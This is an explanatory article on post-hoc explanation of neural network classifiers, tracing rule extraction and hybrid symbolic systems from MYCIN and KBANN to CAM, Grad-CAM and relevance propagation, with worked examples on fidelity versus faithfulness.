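# Explaining a neural network's classifications by turning its activations into words

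## How can a network's activity be turned into a reason in words?

A neural network classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. These networks classify images very well, but they don't give reasons for their labels. One family of methods, which goes back to hybrid systems of the late 1980s, tries to supply the reason afterwards. Users find the parts of the network (or of the photograph) that were most active when the network produced the label, attach a word to each part, and pass the words to a program of explicit rules. That program builds an argument for the label and prints it as a sentence. In some versions, it also flags labels that look wrong.

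### Numbers in, a label out

A network computes in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. A layer is made up of units, and the number a unit produces for a given input is its activation.

Kernels are the units that matter most for explaining a convolutional network, a common design for images. A kernel is a small block of weights that slides across the image or the output of an earlier layer. At each position, the network multiplies the values under the block by the weights, adds the products and usually replaces a negative total with zero. A patch that resembles the kernel's pattern gives a large total. The totals form a grid called a feature map, which records how strongly the pattern appears at each position.

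Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a typical network called VGG-16. It has thirteen convolutional layers, the last of which has 512 kernels, followed by three layers that combine all the feature maps into scores for 365 kinds of scene. The scene with the highest score becomes the label. Training gradually adjusted the network's weights until its labels mostly matched the ones people had given to the training photographs.

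A printout of every multiplication behind a label would be complete, but it would run to billions of lines. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, gives three reasons why deep networks are hard to explain. What a network has learned is spread over a great many weights. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output nonlinearly, so a small change early on can have complicated effects later. And a network can get its labels right through correlations that have little to do with the thing it is supposed to recognise. The review contrasts deep networks with MYCIN, an early medical expert system that could list the rules behind a diagnosis because it used rules to reach it.

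The method has a chance of working with networks because some kernels respond to objects. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) showed that early layers of a scene classifier hold more kernels for colours and simple elements, while later layers hold more that respond to objects and whole scenes. The network had received only scene labels, not object labels. If a kernel in the last convolutional layer responds to beds, one can use the word "bed" in reasoning.

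### Five steps from activation to sentence

The chain runs as follows.

1. Find the hot-spots, meaning whatever was most active or most influential for this output.
2. Name them. The word attached to a hot-spot is its concept label.
3. Reason over the names with a symbolic layer, a program of explicit rules. It may also use background knowledge, which is facts and definitions from outside the network, for example an ontology (a formal hierarchy of concepts).
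4. Write the argument as a sentence.
5. Check the network's output against the argument.

When all this happens to a network that is already trained, and leaves the network unchanged, the method is post-hoc.

Take an invented example. A scene classifier outputs "bedroom" for a photograph. Its last convolutional layer has 512 kernels, and three of them will end up in the explanation:

| Concept label | Strength | Threshold | Above threshold? |
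|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 8.2 | 5.0 | true |
| pillow | 5.1 | 3.0 | true |
| sink | 0.4 | 2.0 | false |

The strength of a kernel is a single number that summarises its whole feature map. The simplest choice is the sum of the map's activations, $s_k = \sum_p A_k(p)$, where $A_k(p)$ is the activation of kernel $k$ at position $p$. The kernel counts as active when $s_k$ exceeds its own threshold $\theta_k$. Turning a number into true or false in this way is called binarisation. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) sets each threshold to the kernel's average strength over the training images.

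Much of the information in the activations has already been lost. Summing them discards their location, so a bed kernel with 8.2 in one corner of the grid has the same strength as a bed kernel with 0.82 in each of ten scattered cells. The threshold then removes the degree of strength, since 8.2 becomes "true" and so would 5.1 or 80. It also removes the ranking of the evidence. Bed has the larger strength, and pillow exceeds its own threshold by the larger factor (1.70 against 1.64), but both become "true".

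How closely rules built on binarised kernels match the network depends on the task. In *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) found that their rules gave the same label as the network for 93% of images when there were two kinds of room to tell apart, but for 46% when there were ten kinds of scene. They attribute the drop to binarising more kernels, though the ten-way network was itself only 70% accurate.

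The next step is to name the kernels. Inside the network, the bed kernel is only an index, say kernel 54. A person or a program examines the images that activate it most strongly and chooses "bed" as the best word. The word is bound to be narrower or wider than what the kernel responds to. For example, kernel 54 may also respond to sofas with blankets on them, which the label leaves out. The problem gets worse with polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, regard such units as a main reason why explanations at the level of single neurons are fragile and often misleading. If the vocabulary has no word for a kernel, the kernel either gets a bad label or is left out of the explanation.

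With the names in place, the symbolic layer has three facts: bed is true, pillow is true, and sink is false. Applying the rule "bedroom if bed and pillow and not sink" to these facts gives the classification "bedroom". In real systems, an algorithm learns such rules from many binarised images. Rule languages of this kind usually rely on negation as failure, so the program treats as false whatever it cannot show to be true. A weak reading on one kernel therefore counts as the absence of a sink, even though the photograph may well contain one, half hidden behind a door, that failed to activate the kernel.

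This step also replaces more of the network's computation than any other in the chain. The network classified the image as "bedroom" by passing 512 feature maps through three layers of weighted sums, while the rule uses three unweighted true-or-false values and leaves out the other 509 kernels. A rule set built to imitate a network in this way is called a surrogate, and nothing so far guarantees that it reaches its classifications the same way the network does.

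The resulting sentence is "This is a bedroom because there is a bed and a pillow and no sink." It leaves out the strengths and thresholds, and the fact that the rule came from other photographs. It also describes a room, whereas the facts in the symbolic layer were about kernels. A more careful version would be accurate but awkward: "The rules give 'bedroom' because the kernels labelled bed and pillow were above their thresholds and the kernel labelled sink was below its own."

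The last step is to compare the rule's answer with the network's. Here they agree, so nothing is flagged. If the network had output "kitchen" on the same three readings, the rule would still have given "bedroom", and the mismatch would have been a reason to look again. But a mismatch doesn't show whether the network or the rule is wrong. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both answers rest on the same activations. If the bed kernel was responding to a sofa, they may both be wrong. Townsend and colleagues print three photographs where both were wrong. In one, the network and the rules both mistook a forest road for a desert road, perhaps because there were too few trees to activate the tree kernels.

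### What the reason is about

The bedroom example uses unit hot-spots, which are kernels inside the network. Other methods use regional hot-spots, which are areas of the photograph, usually drawn as a heat map over it. Bau and colleagues describe the difference as one between where a network looks and what it looks for. A heat map that highlights the lower left corner shows that something there mattered, but not whether it was the mattress, the striped blanket or the shadow on the floor. The bed kernel comes with a word, but its strength doesn't show where in the photograph it was active. The two can work together, because enlarging a kernel's feature map to the size of the photograph shows that location. A heat map cannot mark a missing sink, so conditions with "not" in them need units, or at least a list of names from which "sink" can be absent.

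Researchers call a justification, the reason given for one particular output, a local explanation, while a global explanation describes the whole network. "This is a bedroom because there is a bed and a pillow and no sink" is local. The global explanation is the complete rule set, in which several rules may well lead to "bedroom". A photograph of a student's room with a bare mattress fails the rule above because there is no pillow, but another rule might still classify it as a bedroom, which a reader could not predict from the local explanation alone.

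### Accuracy, fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be right in several senses, and people who build these systems do not always say which one they have measured.

Accuracy is the share of inputs that get the correct label. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the network, correct or not. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik reported both for decision trees they had extracted from networks. On a set of heart-disease records, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the tree 81.8%, while the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of cases.

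Their results on promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins) are more instructive. The tree had an accuracy of 87.6% and a fidelity of only 85.7%, while the network had an accuracy of 90.6%. The task is a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree. From these figures, the tree was right and the network wrong in between 5 and 6% of cases. This would be welcome if the tree were replacing the network, but it is an error in an explanation of the network, because the tree gives a good reason for an answer that the network did not give.

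Faithfulness is the degree to which a justification names what caused the network's output, which requires more than matching that output. Suppose that nearly every bed in the training photographs stood beside a curtain, and that the score for "bedroom" came mostly from a curtain kernel. The rule about beds and pillows could still match the network's label on almost every photograph, so it would have high fidelity while giving a false account of how the network chose the label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that fidelity works as a test of faithfulness only on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. The curtain example violates this assumption because the rule and the network reach the same labels in different ways. Sawant and Krejčí raise the same concern about rule extraction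 in general, noting that in many cases the rules approximate the boundary between labels without explaining the internal computation.

Plausibility is the degree to which a justification sounds right to a person. The bedroom sentence is very plausible, and would be even if the network had relied only on the curtains. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) makes a related distinction between introspective explanations, which aim to show the inner workings of a network, and explanations that point to evidence for the label without access to any particular model. The wording of a sentence about a bed and a pillow doesn't show which kind it is.

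Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An explanation can also help people do their work without being faithful. In another of their thought experiments, a system highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

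Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures only its plausibility. Testing its faithfulness requires changing the network, for instance by forcing the bed kernel to zero, running the photograph again and checking whether the network still classifies it as a bedroom. Even this is indirect evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis about language models, notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on substitute tests, each with its own assumptions, whose results can differ between tasks and models.

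No explanation short enough to read can be perfectly faithful, because it has to leave things out, as the bedroom example did at every step. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore suggest asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given group of similar inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. For example, the bedroom sentence might explain the network's classifications fairly well for photographs of furnished rooms but poorly for photographs of bare mattresses.

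## What did hybrid systems achieve before deep learning, and where did they stop?

Expert systems such as MYCIN had little trouble with faithfulness, because the rules they printed were the ones they had used. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how this worked in MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed bacterial infections. During a consultation, MYCIN recorded every goal it pursued, the rules it tried for that goal and whether each rule succeeded. When the program asked for a fact, a doctor could type WHY to see the reason for the question. Typing HOW showed where a fact had come from.

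In one session, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program printed rule 37 and reported that it had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection was caught outside hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor asked HOW the program had reached the fact about oxygen, it cited rule 27. For the gram stain, it replied "You said so". Translating rules into English took little work, because MYCIN's programmers had built them all from a library of 60 basic functions and written a fill-in-the-blank template for each function.

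MYCIN could show that it had used rule 37, but not why the findings in that rule should point to a particular family of bacteria. Clancey argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that MYCIN's rules condensed underlying models of disease, so the justification for a rule was not in the program.

The bigger problem was writing the rules. Experts found it hard to put what they knew into that form, and the rules coped badly with cases that nobody had foreseen. In *Hybrid Neural Systems*, McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre give the example of an alarm that goes off when a temperature is above 60 and rising, or above 70. Someone has to write further rules for a reading of 65 that is falling. A network learns from examples and usually copes with cases close to them, but it stores what it has learned across all its weights. McGarry and colleagues conclude that individual internal units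 and weights have no conceptual meaning, so they cannot correspond directly to rules or conditions. A network therefore had no rules to print in a MYCIN-style explanation.

### If-then reasons from weights

Gallant, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, tried to get the same kind of answer from a network. His program MACIE (Matrix Controlled Inference Engine) stored its knowledge in a table of weights learned from examples. Gallant found it amusing that MACIE justified its conclusions with if-then rules "even though there are no such rules in the knowledge base" (*Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, 1987).

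His patent, *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, sets out the arithmetic. Each finding $x_i$ has the value +1 if it is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if it is unknown. To test a conclusion, the program multiplies each finding by its weight $w_i$ and adds the products to a constant $w_0$. The conclusion is true if the total is positive and false if it is negative. The program can often stop before it has all the findings. It needs two sums,

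$$S = w_0 + \sum_{\text{known}} w_i x_i, \qquad R = \sum_{\text{unknown}} |w_i|,$$

where $S$ is the total so far and $R$ is the most that the missing findings could add or subtract. Once $|S|$ exceeds $R$, no further answer can change the sign.

Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas, in *An Efficient Hybrid Rule Based Inference Engine with Explanation Capability*, trained a set of weights on Gallant's teaching example, which concerns made-up diseases of the "sarcophagus". For the disease supercilliosis, the constant is −0.4 and the weights are 3.6 for hair loss, 3.6 for swollen feet and −0.8 for red ears. If a patient is known only to have hair loss, $S = 3.2$ and $R = 4.4$, so the diagnosis is still open. The patient's feet are not swollen, which lowers $S$ to −0.4 and leaves $R = 0.8$. The ears are not red, and since a negative weight times −1 is positive, $S$ rises to 0.4. All the symptoms are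 now known and $S$ is positive, so the diagnosis is supercilliosis.

The program uses the same comparison to justify its conclusion. It takes the findings that supported the conclusion, strongest first, until they outweigh everything it has left out. Hair loss alone gives 3.2 against a possible 4.4, which isn't enough. Adding the absence of red ears gives 4.0 against 3.6. The program's explanation is therefore "supercilliosis, because there is hair loss and the ears are not red", which holds whatever the condition of the patient's feet.

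This is stronger than a surrogate's fidelity, because the rule follows from the weights and always matches the unit's output for the patients it covers. But the sentence makes the diagnosis look better supported than it was. It omits the absence of swollen feet because that counted against the diagnosis, even though it cancelled the whole contribution of hair loss and left a margin of only 0.4.

One conclusion can be an input to another. The unit for the drug placibin takes supercilliosis as one of its inputs, and the explanation for choosing placibin is that the patient has supercilliosis and no allergy to the drug. (Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas print the allergy condition as true, presumably a misprint, since the patient in their example has no allergy.) Such explanations are easy to follow when every unit involved has a name. But some problems need extra units that correspond to nothing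 in the expert's vocabulary, and Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas note that these units add rules to the explanation and make it more confusing.

Gallant tested the method on a fictional lemonade factory with eight unreliable gauges and nine possible diagnoses. The network learned in about a minute and scored about 810 points out of 1,000 on noisy examples, compared with 513 for always giving the most common diagnosis. If the other readings fitted the pattern, it could diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges read normal, a case that a handwritten rule about those gauges would have missed.

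### A rule system that watches the outputs

MACIE took named facts as input, whereas the system in Hendler and Dickens's *Integrating Neural Network and Expert Reasoning* (1991) took sound, represented as a long list of numbers. The system, SCRuFFy, was meant for tasks such as controlling an underwater welding robot. A network turned each sample from an acoustic sensor into four outputs, one for the strength of normal welding and three for known faults. A rule system based on OPS5, a language for writing expert systems, determined what to do.

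To connect the two parts, Hendler and Dickens built a "temporal pattern matcher" that stored recent outputs and looked for patterns over time, such as one output being highest while another was increasing. When it found a pattern, it posted a symbol to a shared memory, where the rules could use it. Their printed example shows a fault called streaming as it develops. Several normal samples between the first two rows are omitted here, as in the original.

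| Normal | Streaming | Pattern matcher | Rule system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.930 | 0.015 | normal, no fault increasing | normal operation |
| 0.941 | 0.032 | normal, but streaming increasing | take no action yet |
| 0.923 | 0.228 | normal, but streaming increasing | lower temperature from 40 to 39.8 |
| 0.416 | 0.542 | streaming highest | lower temperature from 39.8 to 37.3 |

The system began to act while "normal" was still by far the highest output, which a program that used only the winning label could not have done. It waited for a second sample before acting, because the first increase might have been an error by the network.

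The symbols left out some information, as binarisation does. In the second row, another fault's output was 0.273, far above the 0.032 for streaming, but the matcher reported only streaming, presumably because its patterns tracked increases rather than levels. The trace is also only a demonstration, in which a simulator supplied the recorded sounds in an order designed to show particular behaviours, and the system printed its suggestions without controlling a welder.

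SCRuFFy's rules explain why the system lowered the temperature, but not why the network classified that sample of sound as streaming, because the symbolic layer had access only to the network's outputs.

### Putting rules in and taking them out

One way to name a network's hidden units is to build the network from rules whose terms already have names. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) does this with KBANN, a program that turns approximate rules into a network. Each intermediate conclusion becomes a hidden unit, and each condition becomes a link with a large weight. KBANN then adds links with small weights between the remaining units, in case the rules missed something. Ordinary training then adjusts all the weights.

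One test of KBANN was recognising promoters in DNA, the task that Craven and Shavlik also used. The biological literature supplied 14 rules, which were so strict that they recognised none of 53 known promoters. KBANN's networks started from these rules and improved on them through training. *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) reports tests on 106 sequences, each classified by a network trained on the other 105. KBANN's networks made 4 errors, standard networks with the same number of hidden units made 8, and a program that learned decision trees made 19. KBANN could also start from quite poor rules. When Towell deliberately corrupted a rule set, KBANN still outperformed a standard network with up to 50% spurious conditions added, but not with more than 25% of the conditions deleted.

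To get rules back out, Towell and Shavlik assumed that every unit was either fully on or fully off. A unit then turns on when the weights of its active links add up to more than its threshold. The obvious method is to search for every set of links that is enough to turn a unit on and write each set as a rule. They implemented a version of this search, called SUBSET, to compare with their own method.

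Their own method looks for M-of-N rules, which are true when at least M of N listed conditions are true. Shavlik works through a unit Z with a threshold of 11 and seven incoming links. Three of the links, from A, C and F, have weights near 6.1, and the other four have weights near 1.1. The program groups similar weights and replaces each with the average of its group. Any two of the large links give at least 12.2, which is above the threshold. One large link together with all four small ones gives

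$$6.1 + 4 \times 1.1 = 10.5,$$

which is below it. The small links therefore can't affect the result, and the program deletes them. What remains is the rule "Z if at least 2 of A, C and F", where SUBSET would have needed three separate rules.

The reduction on a real network is much larger. SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions from the promoter networks, while the M-of-N method produced about one rule per unit. The M-of-N rules also agreed with the network more often, on 99% of the promoter training examples against 87% for SUBSET's rules. On a second task, finding the places where cells cut out superfluous stretches of DNA, the figures were 93% and 86%. Towell and Shavlik call their promoter rules "somewhat murky", though far easier to read than a network with 3,000 links.

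The average figures don't show how poorly the M-of-N rules matched the networks' mistakes. When the promoter network was wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time, and on the other DNA task 31% of the time. These rates come from training examples, on which networks make few mistakes, so they probably rest on few cases. But if they are roughly right, the rules are worst at explaining the network's errors, which are the outputs that most need explaining. Like Craven and Shavlik's decision trees, a rule set can give the right answer where the network gives a wrong one, and so misdescribe what the network does.

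The extraction also changes the network it describes. After averaging weights and deleting links, the program retrains the thresholds to correct the errors this introduces. The final rules match the altered network exactly but may not match the original, and fidelity measures how closely they do.

Using these names also assumes that a hidden unit keeps its meaning during training. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually quite stable in the networks they examined. This gives some support to the assumption for networks built from rules, but a standard network starts with random weights and has no names to preserve. Its weights don't tend to form neat groups either, and Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, concedes that the M-of-N method works well only on knowledge-based networks, though a special training technique can help.

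### Questioning the network from outside

Some methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. RULENEG, one of the techniques listed in *Understanding the data*, takes an input and reverses its features one at a time. If reversing a feature changes the network's label, that feature becomes a condition in the rule for that input. This fails in a simple case. Suppose that either a fever or a rash is enough for a diagnosis, and the patient has both. Reversing one leaves the other in place, so the label never changes and the rule ends up with no conditions.

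TREPAN, the algorithm behind the decision trees of Craven and Shavlik, makes many more queries to the network. An ordinary decision-tree learner splits its examples at every branch, so it soon has only a few left on which to base a decision. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the tests leading to a branch and using the network to label them. It then chooses the M-of-N test that best separates the labels. Craven's thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), is about extracting readable models from networks.

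TREPAN also has to decide which branch to extend next. It gives each one the score

$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity}),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the branch and fidelity is measured on those inputs alone. A branch that receives 30% of inputs at 90% fidelity scores 0.03, while one that receives 5% at 60% scores 0.02. TREPAN extends the busier branch, because it accounts for more of the disagreement.

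TREPAN needs only a classifier's labels, so it works on any classifier, however its units are arranged. But its trees don't show how the network computes those labels. The trees also depend on the invented inputs, some of which may be unlike any the network will receive in use.

### One patient at a time

Most users don't need a rule set for the whole network. A doctor with one patient wants to know why the network gave that patient a particular diagnosis. Around 2000, Vaughn and colleagues explained individual diagnoses made by a network that sorted patients with low back pain into three diagnostic classes. They worked backwards from the output through the hidden units to the patient's findings.

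Suppose a network has three hidden units. For one patient, their activations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and their weights towards the chosen diagnosis are 4, −2 and 5. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives 3.6, −1.6 and 0.5. The first unit supported the diagnosis most. The third has the largest weight but contributed little because it was hardly active. Repeating the calculation one layer down shows which of the patient's findings activated the first unit, and the explanation is a ranked list of those findings.

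This is close to the modern chain because it begins with unit hot-spots for a single input, but it never names the hidden units. It uses them only to trace back to the findings on the patient's form, which already had names.

By the mid-1990s, there were enough rule-extraction methods to need a classification. Andrews and colleagues' *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* grouped them by how much they use the network's internals. Decompositional methods, such as SUBSET and M-of-N extraction, extract rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine them. Pedagogical methods, such as TREPAN, treat the network as a black box and learn rules that connect its inputs to its outputs. Eclectic methods also learn rules from inputs and outputs, but use some knowledge of the network's weights or structure to help.

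The evidence for a pedagogical rule is its agreement with the network's labels, and the curtain example showed how little that agreement reveals about causes. A decompositional rule describes particular units, so one can check it by looking at those units. However, its accuracy depends on the simplifications made in deriving it, and combining many slightly inaccurate rules can produce a badly inaccurate explanation.

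### Why the methods did not scale

All the systems that explained a network's own decision had inputs with names, such as hair loss or the nucleotide at a given position. SCRuFFy's inputs had no names, but its rules did not explain how the network produced its outputs. In a photograph, the inputs are the brightness values of pixels, and a rule about the pixel in row 112 and column 40 would explain nothing. Even a perfect method for extracting rules would have produced useless sentences about photographs until someone found a way to name the units between the inputs and the outputs.

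Size was another obstacle. The promoter network had 228 inputs, 16 hidden units and about 3,000 links. In VGG-16, the scene classifier described earlier, a single kernel in the last convolutional layer has 4,608 weights, more than the whole promoter network had.

With $n$ links there are $2^n$ possible sets to search, which is why SUBSET had to stop early. A cleverer search would not always help, because the rules themselves can be too many. Take a unit with 20 equal inputs that turns on when at least 10 of them are on. Each set of exactly 10 inputs is enough, and no smaller set is, so a complete list of plain "if A and B and ..." rules has

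$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

entries. A single M-of-N rule covers them all. This explosion therefore belongs to the rule language, and a better language can remove it for units with a regular pattern of weights. Alexander and Mozer showed in 1994 that, for a single unit, a program can find the best-matching conjunction or disjunction in time proportional to the number of inputs.

Whole networks are harder to turn into rules, however the rules are worded. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) addresses the complexity of both tasks. A standard construction shows why extraction is hard. It starts with a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", all of which must be true together. One hidden unit represents each clause, and an output unit turns on only when every hidden unit is on. The resulting small network outputs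 "true" for exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula.

Suppose a fast program could find the smallest set of rules for "true" that matches any given network exactly. For this network, it would return an empty set precisely when no input satisfies the formula. It would therefore solve satisfiability, which has no fast general method unless P = NP, and most computer scientists doubt that. Finding the smallest exact rule set is thus NP-hard.

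Extracting rules from a network's labels alone has a simpler limit, which doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. A network can give one label to a single combination of inputs and the other label to all the rest, so a program that uses only the labels may have to try almost every combination before it finds the exception. A DNA sequence of 57 nucleotides has $4^{57}$ possible combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{34}$. The extracted rules could agree with the network on every test anyone runs and still miss that case.

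These results concern exact answers in the worst case. They don't rule out good approximations, or fast extraction from networks with a simple structure, such as KBANN's. They also allow methods that confirm some rules and leave others undecided. Thrun's validity interval analysis is roughly such a method. It passes ranges of activation through a network to test whether a rule can ever fail. A rule that passes holds for every input it covers, but the method may fail to confirm a correct rule.

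Restricting an explanation to a single output doesn't always make it easy to find. Gallant's comparison of $S$ with $R$ finds a sufficient reason almost instantly for one unit, but for a network with a hidden layer, even checking a proposed reason can be as hard as satisfiability, because this means showing that the label would stay the same whatever values the omitted inputs took. Finding the units that were most active for one photograph takes one run of the network and no search, but it doesn't guarantee that those units were enough to produce the label.

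## How are the hot-spots found?

Running a network once produces an activation for every unit at every position. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, so one photograph produces about 100,000 activations there. Finding the hot-spots requires a rule for deciding which of these activations contributed to the label. Rules that pick out regions of the photograph can start from the same activations as rules that pick out units.

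### Heat maps from feature maps

The arithmetic is easiest in a network that ends simply. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that add up each feature map of the last convolutional layer and then compute every class score as a weighted sum of the totals. If $A_k(p)$ is the activation of kernel $k$ at position $p$, and $w_k^c$ is that kernel's weight towards class $c$, the score is

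$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_p A_k(p) = \sum_p \sum_k w_k^c A_k(p).$$

Both sides contain the same products, added in a different order. On the right, the inner sum belongs to a single position:

$$M_c(p) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(p).$$

So $M_c(p)$ is exactly what position $p$ adds to the score. The grid of these values is the class activation map (CAM), and enlarging it to the size of the photograph gives a heat map. Each class has its own weights, so it has its own map. On a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the rounded upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

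Most networks don't end this way. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers of well-known networks, put the simpler ending in their place and retrain them on 1.3 million images. Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 percentage points, though the error of one network, AlexNet, rose from 42.6% to 51.1% before they added two more layers to compensate. The maps explain the rebuilt networks, so they are little help to someone who wants to know why the original network gave a label.

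To test the maps, they drew a box around the largest bright area and compared it with boxes drawn by people. For 37.1% of images, none of their best network's five guesses had both the right label and the right box, which is close to the 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on hand-drawn boxes. This is an impressive result for finding objects, but weaker evidence that the maps are faithful, because a network might recognise boats by the water around them, and a faithful map would then highlight the water instead of the boat.

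Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a way to make such maps without rebuilding the network. When several layers separate the kernels from the score, no single weight connects a kernel to a class. Grad-CAM estimates one from the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score would change if an activation rose slightly. It averages the gradient over all $Z$ positions in the feature map, then weights the maps, adds them and keeps the positive part:

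$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_p \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(p)}, \qquad L_c(p) = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(p)\Big).$$

For a network with the simple ending, $\alpha_k^c$ equals $w_k^c$ up to a constant factor, so Grad-CAM gives the same pattern as CAM, except that it sets negative cells to zero.

Take two tiny feature maps, one from a bed kernel and one from a sink kernel, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 towards "bedroom":

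$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&-0.2\\0.5&-0.4\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The heat map is brightest at the upper left, where the bed is, and blank on the right, where the sink is. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because they probably belong to other classes, and found that without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the intended class. But dropping them hides the evidence against the label: the two positive cells add up to 2.5, while all four add up to 1.9. Reversing the signs of the weights highlights the sink, with 0.2 and 0.4 in the right-hand cells. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, since removing what it highlights would make the network more confident in "bedroom".

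Averaging the gradient can also hide a kernel that mattered. Suppose a kernel's gradient is 1 on the left of the photograph and −1 on the right, so that activity on the left raises the score and activity on the right lowers it by the same amount. The average gradient is zero. If the kernel has an activation of 3 on the left and none on the right, it adds 3 to the score but contributes nothing to the heat map.

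Selvaraju and colleagues checked Grad-CAM against occlusion, which means covering one patch of the photograph at a time and recording how much the score changes. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. It may be, but 0.254 is still a weak correlation, so Grad-CAM's ranking of the patches only loosely matches how much covering each one changes the score.

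### Sending the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) continues all the way down to the pixels, much as Vaughn's method traced a back-pain diagnosis to the patient's findings. It divides the class score among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed (its activation times its weight), and then repeats the division one layer further down. In the basic rule, unit $i$ receives

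$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the layer above and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to it. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares the process to current in an electrical circuit, because none is lost along the way. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2.

Relevance scores can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. Inputs that contributed 3 and −2.9 to the same unit would receive 180 and −174. One common variant adds a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the inputs receive 90 and −87, but their total falls from 6 to 3, so half of the unit's relevance is lost. Another variant favours positive contributions. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) criticises the need to adjust these settings, or mix the rules,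 for each dataset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some rules can also assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output.

### Which units mattered?

Summing the products $w_k^c A_k(p)$ over the kernels gives the class activation map's value at each position. Summing them over the positions instead gives a value for each kernel, which can be used to rank the kernels. In the two-by-two example, the bed kernel contributes 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the sink kernel contributes −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, so the total is again 1.9.

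This method ranks kernels by activation times weight. Two alternatives are to rank them by activation alone, or to switch each one off and measure how far the score falls. When the network ends in a plain weighted sum, switching a kernel off lowers the score by exactly its activation times its weight, so switching off gives the same ranking as activation times weight. The two rankings can differ when more layers follow. Selvaraju and colleagues describe their weight as a "partial linearization" of those layers, which means it treats them as a straight line near the current activations. Switching a kernel off can move its activation well outside the range where that approximation holds.

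Suppose that the score for "bedroom" is

$$S = 0.1 \times \text{wall} + \max(0, \text{bed} - 4) + 0.8 \times \text{pillow},$$

so that a later unit ignores the bed kernel until its strength passes 4. For one photograph the strengths are 10, 6 and 4, and the score is 6.2.

| Kernel | Activation | Weight (gradient) | Activation × weight | Fall in score when switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall | **10** | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
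| bed | 6 | 1.0 | **6.0** | 2.0 |
| pillow | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | **3.2** |

Each method ranks a different kernel first, so a sentence that named only the top kernel would give a different reason for the label depending on the method. The wall kernel is the most active, but it hardly affects this score. The bed kernel has the steepest gradient, and multiplying that gradient by the kernel's whole activation credits it with 6.0, although the first 4 units of activation had no effect on the score. The pillow kernel causes the largest fall in the score.

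A more basic weakness of ranking by raw activation is that a kernel's scale is arbitrary. In a network that only replaces negative totals with zero, doubling a kernel's output and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but may move the kernel to the top of the ranking. Comparing each kernel with its own average over the training images, as ERIC does, removes this problem but still ignores the class.

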